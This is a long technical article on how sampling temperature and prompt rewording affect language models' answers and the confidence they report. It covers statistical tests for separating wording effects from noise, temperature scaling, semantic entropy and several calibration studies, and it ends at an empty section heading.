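AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page about a slightly older Claude model, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Google warns that values below 1.0 can make Gemini 3 repeat itself in a loop or do worse on complex mathematics and reasoning. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise may therefore also lower the model's accuracy. If testers turn off reasoning so they can control the temperature, their results may not apply to the model with reasoning on.

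An ignored temperature setting can mislead a tester more than a rejected one, because the request succeeds and the tester reports a temperature that the model never used. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies, and according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, any temperature in a request for that model has no effect. A tester can check for this by running a few open-ended prompts 20 times each at both the lowest and highest values the service accepts. If the responses are no more varied at the higher value, the setting probably isn't working.

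A tester who can't set the temperature can still measure the noise by repeating each prompt at the default settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gives an example with GPT-5, which doesn't let users set a temperature. The model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three identical runs. In each run, about 96% of the test cases were valid, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid ones changed between runs. The test report should give the provider, model version, date and reasoning level, since any of these could affect the noise. To study temperature itself, a tester needs a model that accepts the setting, such as an open model run locally, and the results may not carry over to a commercial model.

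### Separating a wording effect from noise

If a tester runs an original prompt and a reworded one once each and the answers differ, either the rewording or temperature noise could be the cause. To separate them, the tester must run every wording several times, including the original. Wording has an effect if answers to different wordings disagree more often than repeated answers to the same wording do.

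Suppose one wording of a question gives "yes" in 9 of 10 repeats and another gives "yes" in 6 of 10. Chance could easily produce this difference. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if wording makes no difference. Five of the 20 answers are "no", and there are 15,504 ways to place them among the 20 repeats. In 4,704 of these, one wording gets at least four of the five. The p-value is therefore 4,704 / 15,504 = 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

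Ten repeats don't show that the wording is harmless either. If the true rates of "yes" were 90% and 60%, a test with ten repeats per wording would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 15% of the time. A standard formula estimates how many repeats per wording, n, would raise this to 80%:

n ≈ [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the formula gives 32 repeats of each wording. Fisher's test is stricter than the formula assumes, and correcting for this raises the number to about 38. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.8 would take about 220.

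Few testers can do this for every question, and most need a result only for the test as a whole. They can get one with far fewer repeats by counting the pairs of answers that disagree on each question and averaging the counts over all questions. In the example, the pairs are as follows.

| Pairs of answers | Pairs that disagree | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeats of the first wording | 9 of 45 | 20% |
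| Two repeats of the second wording | 24 of 45 | 53% |
| One repeat of each wording | 42 of 100 | 42% |

Repeats of the same wording disagree 37% of the time on average, so changing the wording adds only about 5 percentage points of disagreement. Over many tests, this increase averages (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates for the two wordings. For rates of 90% and 60%, that is 9 points.

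If the tester repeats only the first wording, the original, the comparison is between 42% and 20%, and the excess looks like 22 points. Most of that excess arises because the second wording gives less consistent answers. This is also an effect of the rewording, and users would notice it, but it differs from a shift towards another answer. A report should give the disagreement rate for repeats of the original as well as the average for all the wordings.

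Suppose a tester asks 200 questions in two wordings, five times per wording, for 2,000 answers in all. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on every question, the standard error of the average excess is about 0.4 points. If rewording then lowers that rate to 60% on one question in ten, the average excess would be 0.9 points, just large enough to give the test a reasonable chance of detecting it. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the wording labels among each question's repeats thousands of times and count how often the excess is at least as large as the observed one. Testing each question separately at the 0.05 level would be misleading, because up to ten of the 200 could appear significant by chance.

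For overall accuracy, Blackwell and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which is the range in which the average score of a future set of runs should fall:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the average score over n runs, s is the standard deviation of those scores, n′ is the number of future runs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the original prompts score 79%, 80%, 80%, 81% and 82% in five runs. The average is 80.4%, s is 1.14 points and t is 2.78, so the 95% interval for one more run is 76.9% to 83.9%. If a reworded version scores 78% in a single run, it falls inside that interval, and the difference could be noise. The interval for the average of five more runs is narrower, at 78.4% to 82.4%, so an average of 78% over five runs would be evidence of a wording effect. Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three runs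 to estimate an average score precisely at temperature zero with a fixed seed, but individual answers may still vary between runs.

The order of the runs also matters. If a tester runs all the repeats of one wording when the server is busy and all those of another when it is quiet, the difference in load could look like a wording effect. Running the repeats of all the wordings in random order spreads such changes across them.

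Testers who can choose the temperature should use the one that users will get. Greedy decoding needs fewer repeats, but it can exaggerate some wording effects and hide others. If two wordings give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their greedy answers are opposites, although users would hardly notice a difference at a temperature of 1. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, both greedy answers are "yes", but at a temperature of 1 the first wording would give "no" 5% of the time and the second 40%.

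## What temperature does to reported confidence

The effect of temperature on a confidence figure depends on where the figure comes from. For a token probability, the softmax formula gives the exact change. Agreement rates across repeated samples tend to be higher at low temperatures. Temperature can also raise or lower the confidence a model states in its answer, but there is no general rule for which will happen.

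### Token probability

Suppose a question has two possible answers of one token each, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the first a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 99%. A temperature of 2 takes their square root, 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The model's raw scores are the same in all three cases, so the higher probability at 0.5 is no evidence that the answer is more likely to be right.

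A logged probability may be calculated before or after temperature is applied. vLLM, a program for running open models, offers both. According to *Differences from V0*, a page in its user guide, version 1 by default returns probabilities calculated before any adjustment. In "processed" mode, it returns probabilities calculated after temperature and top-p are applied. *How to get probs directly*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, describes the same default.

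A tester who runs the example at a temperature of 0.5 could therefore find either 0.90 or 0.99 in the log. With a top-p threshold of 0.80, the software would discard the second token, and the processed figure would be 1.00. The processed figure is the probability with which the software drew the token. The unprocessed figure is easier to compare between tests because it doesn't depend on the sampling settings.

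If the documentation doesn't specify whether the logged probabilities were calculated before or after the division by temperature, a tester can send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the probabilities listed for the first token. If they match, apart from tiny rounding differences, they were calculated before the division. This check works only for the first token, because the two responses may differ after that and each later probability depends on the text before it. In longer answers, even probabilities calculated before the division can therefore change with temperature.

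### Temperature scaling

Dividing the raw scores by a number, T, can also correct confidence figures that are too high or too low. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularized this method, called temperature scaling. The tester records the model's raw scores on questions with known answers, finds the single value of T that makes the probabilities best match the results, and uses it to calculate confidence on new questions. The sampling temperature can stay the same, so the model's answers don't change.

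For example, suppose a model answers ten two-option questions with a probability of 90% each and gets seven right. To turn 90% into 70%, the tester needs a T that reduces odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 7 to 3:

T = ln(9) / ln(7/3) ≈ 2.6

Temperature scaling then applies the same temperature to every other answer. A probability of 99% becomes 85%, and one of 60% becomes 54%. If the model's 99% answers were right 97% of the time, scaling would make their probabilities less accurate while improving those at 90%.

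Corrections for real models can be larger. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a fitted temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. At that temperature, a probability of 99% becomes 80%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes fitting the temperature on 1,000 four-option factual questions, separate from the 1,000 in the main experiment. It also states that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps confidence figures in the same order. The order always stays the same with two options, but it can change with more. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 on another. At T = 1 the model is more confident on the first question. At T = 0.5 the leading probabilities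 become 0.60 and 0.78, so it is more confident on the second. AUROC can therefore change slightly, and a tester should recalculate it after the fit.

Temperature scaling helps little when the model puts almost all the probability on one token for every question. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes this pattern in models answering scientific questions. It argues that changing the temperature could not fix the problem because, when the top token is always far ahead, differences in the size of its lead are mostly noise. The paper did not test other temperatures, and gives this argument as its reason. A high enough temperature would still lower average confidence to match average accuracy. But if the top token's lead is as large for wrong answers as for right ones, the adjusted confidence would not be any higher for right answers.

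Reasoning models are especially prone to this problem. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer usually follows from it, so the answer token has a probability close to 1 even if another attempt at reasoning would have led elsewhere. The overall probability of an answer y to a question x depends on all the possible chains of reasoning r:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose a moderation model judges the same post ten times and, after reasoning, concludes in seven of those runs that it breaks the rules. Each run's conclusion has a token probability of 0.99, but averaging over the ten runs puts the probability that the post breaks the rules at about 0.70. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses repeated sampling for this reason, and reports that it moved some extreme probabilities towards the middle.

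### Agreement rate and semantic entropy

For a one-token answer, the expected agreement rate equals the token's probability at the temperature used for the repeats. The table uses the same question with odds of 9 to 1.

| Temperature of the repeats | Expected share giving the leading answer | Chance that ten repeats all give it | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% | 0.10 bits |
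| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 0.81 bits |

A report that "all ten answers agreed" is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, because full agreement on this question is usual at 0.5 but would be surprising at 2.

The last column applies the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used in *Nature* in 2024 to detect answers that a model had made up. Their method starts with several sampled answers to the same question. A smaller language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

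H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of group k. A tester with access to token probabilities can estimate it by adding up the sequence likelihoods of the answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Otherwise, the tester can use the share of answers that fall in the group.

Grouping answers by meaning stops differences in phrasing from counting as uncertainty. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in one group, and "Jessica" in another. But Lamb and colleagues found that standard models often failed to match "20" with "twenty", so they converted numbers and dates to a common format before grouping. Higher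 temperatures probably make phrasing more varied, which gives the grouping model more chances to split answers that mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy depends on temperature, just as the agreement rate does. Suppose a developer tests a system at a temperature of 0.5 and sends every answer with an entropy above 0.5 bits to a person. If the developer later raises the temperature to 2, the entropy for the question in the table will exceed that threshold on average, although the model's raw scores for the question haven't changed.

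For answers that follow a chain of reasoning, no simple formula gives the agreement rate, so testers have to measure it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues measured it for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. The model answered each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average share of repeats that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5.

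Accuracy fell much less than the agreement rate. It stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6 and was 33% at 2.0, where 8% of the responses did not contain an answer in the required format. The agreement rate would have greatly overestimated the chance of a correct answer at the lowest temperature and probably underestimated it slightly at the highest. It could have matched accuracy at some temperature in between, but a tester would need questions with known answers to find that temperature.

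Repeated sampling may also be unnecessary for short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, and compared three signals:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of probability over the first token of one greedy answer | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten answers sampled at 0.7 | 0.793 |
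| Stated confidence | 0.700 |

The first-token signal requires only one answer, and combining it with agreement raised AUROC by just 0.021 on average. Gabriel and Wang conclude that sampling mostly uses extra computation to estimate uncertainty already visible in the first token. In three of their six combinations of model and question set, the first-token signal was not significantly better than agreement, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. The result covers short answers without reasoning. When a model reasons first, the first token of its answer has the problem described above.

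### Choosing a temperature for the repeats

At a low temperature, repeated answers agree so often that their agreement rate no longer distinguishes secure answers from doubtful ones. Suppose the odds for the leading answer are 9 to 1 on one question and 3 to 1 on another. At a temperature of 1, the expected agreement rates are 90% and 75%. At 0.25, the chance that ten repeats all give the leading answer is 99.8% on the first question and 88% on the second, so both would usually show 100% agreement.

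*Generating with Confidence* (2023) was an early test of methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its sampled answers agree. Most of its models ran at a temperature of 1, and lowering this to 0.5 made their uncertainty harder to estimate. According to the paper, these methods are unlikely to work at all at very low temperatures. Very high temperatures also cause a problem, because answers start to vary even on questions the model can answer reliably.

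The best setting between these extremes depends on the task. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), calibration was worst at a temperature of 0 and, for most judges, best at 0.7. In the content moderation paper, the best temperature for repeated sampling was between 0.7 and 1.0. These are useful starting points, but the best temperature may be different for another model or task.

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) propose varying the temperature between repeats instead of choosing one, which prevents a single badly chosen temperature from determining the result. If the repeats for the 9-to-1 question were split equally among temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, the expected agreement rate would be 88%, the average of 99%, 90% and 75%.

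Cecere and colleagues report that this gave better uncertainty estimates than fixed temperatures chosen without tuning. They found no statistically significant difference between this method and the "oracle" temperature, the one that is best in hindsight for a given model and dataset. That is encouraging, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The method also does not establish whether 88% is the right figure, because a mixture of temperatures may rank answers well without its confidence levels matching the share of answers that are correct.

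Lamb and colleagues instead fitted T to labelled data with temperature scaling, then sampled the repeats at the fitted value. They compared this with fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, which earlier work on semantic entropy had used. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, and each gave ten answers per question.

In two of the three question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the models answered factual questions from memory. The third, SQuAD, gave them a passage containing the answer. The table shows the calibration error of the agreement rate, calculated like the expected calibration error but with the same number of answers in every bin.

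| Model and question set | Worse fixed temperature | Better fixed temperature | Fitted temperature | Fitted value of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
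| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Ministral, SQuAD | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

On the questions answered from memory, fitting the temperature gave better calibration than either fixed temperature in five of six cases, often by a wide margin. On SQuAD, it made calibration slightly worse for all three models. The models got about 95% of the SQuAD questions right, so their high agreement was justified, with little overconfidence to correct.

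Fitting the temperature also improved discrimination, even on SQuAD. For Qwen, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 at the better fixed temperature to 0.78 on SQuAD, and by about 0.02 on the other two sets. Lamb and colleagues got these figures by judging the answer from the most confident group. When they judged the greedy answer instead, the gain on SQuAD was about half as large. A developer who keeps greedy answers and uses the fitted temperature only for the repeated samples that measure confidence should expect the smaller gain.

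The fitted values also varied widely. For the agreement rate, Ministral's fitted value was 1.09 on SQuAD and 1.70 on Natural Questions, so a value fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 labelled questions from each set for the fit. Most developers have far fewer, although fitting a single number probably takes far fewer. The scoring was also lenient, because they checked up to four answers from the most confident group and counted the model as right if any matched the reference answer.

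### Stated confidence

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. A model's stated confidence is ordinary text, so temperature affects its tokens as it does any others. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model would follow a particular answer with a confidence figure of 95, 90 or 60, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

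| Temperature | Chance of writing 95 | Chance of writing 90 | Chance of writing 60 | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 90.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 86.5 |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 84.2 |

A user who asks once sees only one of these numbers. At temperature 1, one user in five would see 60 and half would see 95 for the same answer to the same question. With greedy decoding, everyone would see 95, which looks steadier but hides how much the figure could have varied.

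In this example the average falls as the temperature rises, because the most probable number is also the highest. If 95 and 60 swapped probabilities, the average would rise from 60 under greedy decoding to 70.8, 76.0 and 78.9. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't necessarily lower reported confidence.

The table also assumes that each number is a single token. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so they first choose between 9 and 6 and then choose the second digit. The average at a temperature of 0.5 would then be 91.7 instead of 90.1. The averages differ because temperature is applied to each token separately, which is also why it can change which complete answer is most probable.

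Temperature can also affect stated confidence indirectly, by changing the answer or reasoning that the confidence figure refers to. Suppose a model states 95 whenever it gives answer A and 60 whenever it gives answer B, and the odds of A over B are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Its average stated confidence is then 94.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 91.5 at 1 and 86.3 at 2. The average falls because the model gives answer B more often at higher temperatures, even though its stated confidence in each answer stays the same.

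A tester can separate the two effects by asking for confidence in a second call. To measure the direct effect, the tester keeps one answer fixed and asks for confidence in it many times at each temperature. To measure the indirect effect, the tester samples answers at different temperatures but always asks for confidence at the same setting, such as greedy decoding. If the model gives its answer and confidence in one response, the tester can measure only the combined effect.

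### Measurements of stated confidence

Few experiments have measured stated confidence across temperatures. The most direct evidence comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who tested a forecasting model that wrote its reasoning, answer and confidence in one response. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the model's average stated confidence stayed near 50%, while agreement between its answers fell by more than half. The model was overconfident throughout. Its calibration error was 0.126 at a temperature of 0.4, 0.118 at 0.8, 0.122 at 1.2 and 0.107 at 1.6.

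The stable average doesn't show that the figure for each question was stable. Some figures may have risen while others fell, or the direct and indirect effects may have cancelled out. The model was also unusual because its developers had trained it for forecasting, and the prompt explained that a scoring rule would penalise misplaced confidence. A general-purpose model that chooses between a few round numbers might behave differently.

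A test by Sarfati and colleagues helps explain why the indirect effect could be small. They had a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, answer questions both normally and immediately, without reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same in both cases, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions. If removing the reasoning barely changes the stated confidence, small changes to the reasoning caused by temperature may not change it much either.

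This fits the finding by Xia and colleagues that stated confidence differed only slightly between sampled answers with different meanings. In both cases, stated confidence seems to depend more on the question than on the particular answer, so temperature can make the answers vary without changing the confidence much.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at the temperature each developer recommends, and at half and a quarter of that. For each question, they compared the model's confidence with its expected accuracy, the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. When the temperature fell from half to a quarter of the recommended value, the Brier score of stated confidence on TriviaQA rose from 0.288 to 0.295 for OLMo, from 0.257 to 0.261 for Qwen and from 0.163 to 0.186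 for gpt-oss.

These small changes don't show how far the stated figures moved. A lower temperature tends to push expected accuracy on each question towards 0 or 1, so the score could change even if the model stated exactly the same confidence each time. Yang and colleagues separate these two parts of the ordinary Brier score with a formula:

expected Brier score = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

Here s is the confidence and μ is the model's expected accuracy on the question. The first term measures the error in the confidence, and the second measures how much the correctness of the answers varies. If the right answer has odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and the model always states 90%, the score is 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. At a temperature of 2, μ falls to 0.75 and the score rises to 0.0225 + 0.1875 = 0.21. Most of the increase comes from less consistent answers, so anyone comparing Brier scores between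 temperatures should report the two terms separately.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models predict whether scientists had assigned climate statements low, medium, high or very high confidence. In a small check, the predictions were "largely consistent" over several runs at a temperature of 1, but the paper gives no figures for it. The models were also predicting the scientists' confidence rather than reporting confidence in their own answers.

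This evidence is limited. The only detailed comparison covers one specialised model with 8 billion parameters, and it can't separate the two effects. Many of the latest commercial models don't let users set the temperature, so testers can measure how much the stated confidence varies between repeats at the default setting, but not how temperature affects it.

### Whether models can tell their own temperature

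In the example with odds of 9 to 1, a stated confidence of 90% is accurate only at a temperature of 1. It is too low at 0.5, where the model gives the right answer 99% of the time, and too high at 2, where it does so 75% of the time. To adjust its figure, the model would need information about the temperature. But the software applies temperature after the model has calculated its raw scores, so the setting is not part of the model's input. Unless the prompt mentions it, the only evidence of the temperature is the text the model has already written.

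Comşa and Shanahan (2025) described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then appeared to judge correctly whether its temperature setting was high or low. They considered this a limited form of introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the judgement. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argued that an outside observer could make the same judgement from the same text. They compared the model to a person who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever.

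Song and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

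In a second experiment, Song and colleagues used only sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model judged its own temperature right after writing a sentence, and the models also judged sentences written by themselves and by one another. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

A short sentence may contain too little evidence for anyone to judge the temperature it was generated at, and a longer text might contain more. The four models are also older than current ones. But the results give no reason to expect a model to lower its stated confidence when a user raises the temperature.

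## What rewording does to reported confidence

The confidence a model states usually changes very little when testers reword the instruction to answer, for example from "Answer the question" to "Provide an answer for the question". It can change a lot when they reword the request for confidence, for example from "State your confidence from 0 to 100" to "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" The question itself is a third part of the prompt, and a tester needs to know which of the three has changed.

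### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Calibration and discrimination both depend on knowing which answers are right. Xia and colleagues added three measures that need no answer key. The first, robustness, is high if confidence stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes but the meaning of the answer doesn't:

robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ SDᵢ

Here N is the number of questions, and SDᵢ is the standard deviation of the confidence on question i, across the wordings whose answers matched the default answer in meaning. Stability uses the same formula for answers sampled from a single prompt, and covers the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity is high if confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning:

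sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Dᵢ(largest, smallest) − Dᵢ(largest, largest)|

D is the average difference in confidence between the answers in two groups, and "largest" and "smallest" are the groups with the most and the fewest answers. To allow for ordinary variation, the second D compares each answer in the largest group with every answer in that group, including itself. The table applies the formulas to a model that answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once when asked for the capital of Australia.

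| Confidence in "Canberra" | Confidence in "Sydney" | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the figure for "Sydney" differs from the figures for "Canberra" by no more than the "Canberra" figures differ from each other, so sensitivity is zero.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence, so a model that gave "Canberra" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.9 would also score 0.60. In the earlier example about lenses, Llama 3.3 70B stated full confidence in the wrong answer and none in the right one, and scored a perfect 1.00 for both stability and sensitivity. These measures can therefore supplement AUROC but can't replace it.

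### Results for ten confidence methods

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on GPT-4o and ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used ten wordings of the instruction and 1,000 test questions from each of four sets. The table shows the averages for PopQA, a set of short factual questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Calibration error | AUROC |
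|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Boosted probability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Hidden score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
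| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| P(IK) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Calib1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

Platt scaling adjusts the sequence likelihood using labelled data, and boosted probability is another score based on token probabilities. The four methods after P(True) use the model's internal states. Calib1 is a separate small model that takes the question and answer as input.

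Stated confidence hardly changed with the wording or the answer. On SciQ, an easier set of science questions, it scored 0.99 for robustness and 0.03 for sensitivity, with a calibration error of 0.15. On PopQA, accuracy was up to about 50 percentage points lower and the calibration error was 46 points higher, as one would expect if the models stated roughly the same confidence on both sets.

P(IK) shows why high robustness and stability aren't enough. Like the difficulty-based estimator in the earlier simulation, it uses only the question, so it can't reflect the answer. Stated confidence comes after the answer and could reflect it, but rarely does so by much. The sensitivity of stated confidence averaged 0.084 when two sampled answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.089 when one was right and the other wrong. For P(True), the average rose from 0.231 to 0.347.

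Severe failures can also occur despite a high average. Asked about the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five. The question wrongly gives titanium's atomic weight as 22, which is its atomic number. That error might justify some doubt, but the amount of doubt should not depend on how the instruction is worded.

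The robustness scores apply only to mild rewording. Xia and colleagues changed the instruction but not the question, and they excluded any wording that changed the meaning of the answer. The scores therefore don't cover the cases that matter most to a user. The test also leaves out agreement rates, because the new measures themselves compare several answers to one question. Alkaeed and colleagues reworded the questions but measured token probability.

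### Changing the confidence request

Xia and colleagues also tested seven versions of the confidence request, changing nothing else. The versions used different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Stated confidence for a question had an average standard deviation of 8.7 points on a 100-point scale (robustness 0.913), compared with 1.4 points (robustness 0.986) when they varied the instruction.

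The researchers always asked for stated confidence in a second call, after the model had answered. They suggest that when rewording the instruction left the answer unchanged, the model wrote nearly the same number because the second call contained nearly the same text. Rewording the confidence request changed that text directly.

Part of the larger variation comes from converting phrases into numbers. The strongest phrase, "Almost Certain", counted as 0.95, so if a model wrote 100% in one version and chose that phrase in another, its reported confidence would differ by five points. Larger models gave more consistent figures, especially when only the scale or the key word changed.

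### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models use only a small part of a 100-point confidence scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent confidence figures made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of its replies, and was right in 79% of them. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar pattern in models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where most figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

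Unusual scales weaken models' preference for round numbers but don't eliminate it. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence scores from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's scores fell clearly outside the range.

Converting confidence figures from different scales to a common one can create false differences. A figure of 90 converts to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 100, but to (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100. A model that writes 90 in both cases appears to lose 15 percentage points of confidence, although only the scale has changed. Dai and Wang found that models' figures still clustered near the top when the scale started at 60.

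One study recommends a scale from 0 to 20 for reported confidence. Its main measure, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could do so given the model's ability at the task. A score of 1 means confidence separates them as well as that ability allows. All seven models in this comparison scored higher on the 20-point scale than on a 100-point scale, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. One possible reason is that each step on the shorter scale is worth five percentage points, which suits models that favour multiples of five. The score depends on where the analyst draws the line between high and low confidence, so a tester should check that AUROC improves too.

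Telling GPT-5.2, the only model tested with an assigned role, to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed its efficiency. Reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered it slightly. The advantage of the 20-point scale stayed the same in both cases and at higher temperatures.

### One call or two, and one guess or several

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared ways of prompting five models, all now old, to state their confidence. They asked for the answer and its probability in one call or in two, and for one guess or several, each with a probability. When there were several guesses, they used the one with the highest probability. The table shows GPT-3.5's expected calibration error on SciQ.

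| Guesses requested | Answer and confidence in one call | Confidence in a second call |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.234 | 0.340 |
| Two | 0.132 | 0.169 |
| Four | 0.065 | 0.130 |

Asking for four guesses in one call cut the error in stated confidence by more than two thirds. A likely reason is that a model states lower confidence in its first answer when it has to divide its confidence among several. The change mostly corrected the overall level of confidence. It barely affected a measure of how much accuracy improves when the least confident answers are dropped, which was 0.744 with one guess and 0.763 with four.

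Confidence stated in words was about as well calibrated as confidence stated in numbers, but the result depended on how Tian and colleagues converted the words to probabilities. GPT-3.5's calibration error on SciQ was 0.166 when they gave each phrase the value people had assigned to it in a survey, and 0.064 when they used the model's actual accuracy for that phrase on other questions.

Xiong and colleagues compared five ways of asking and found that none was best for every model and task. They also found that good calibration can occur without discrimination. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% of school maths problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

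### When numbers and choices disagree

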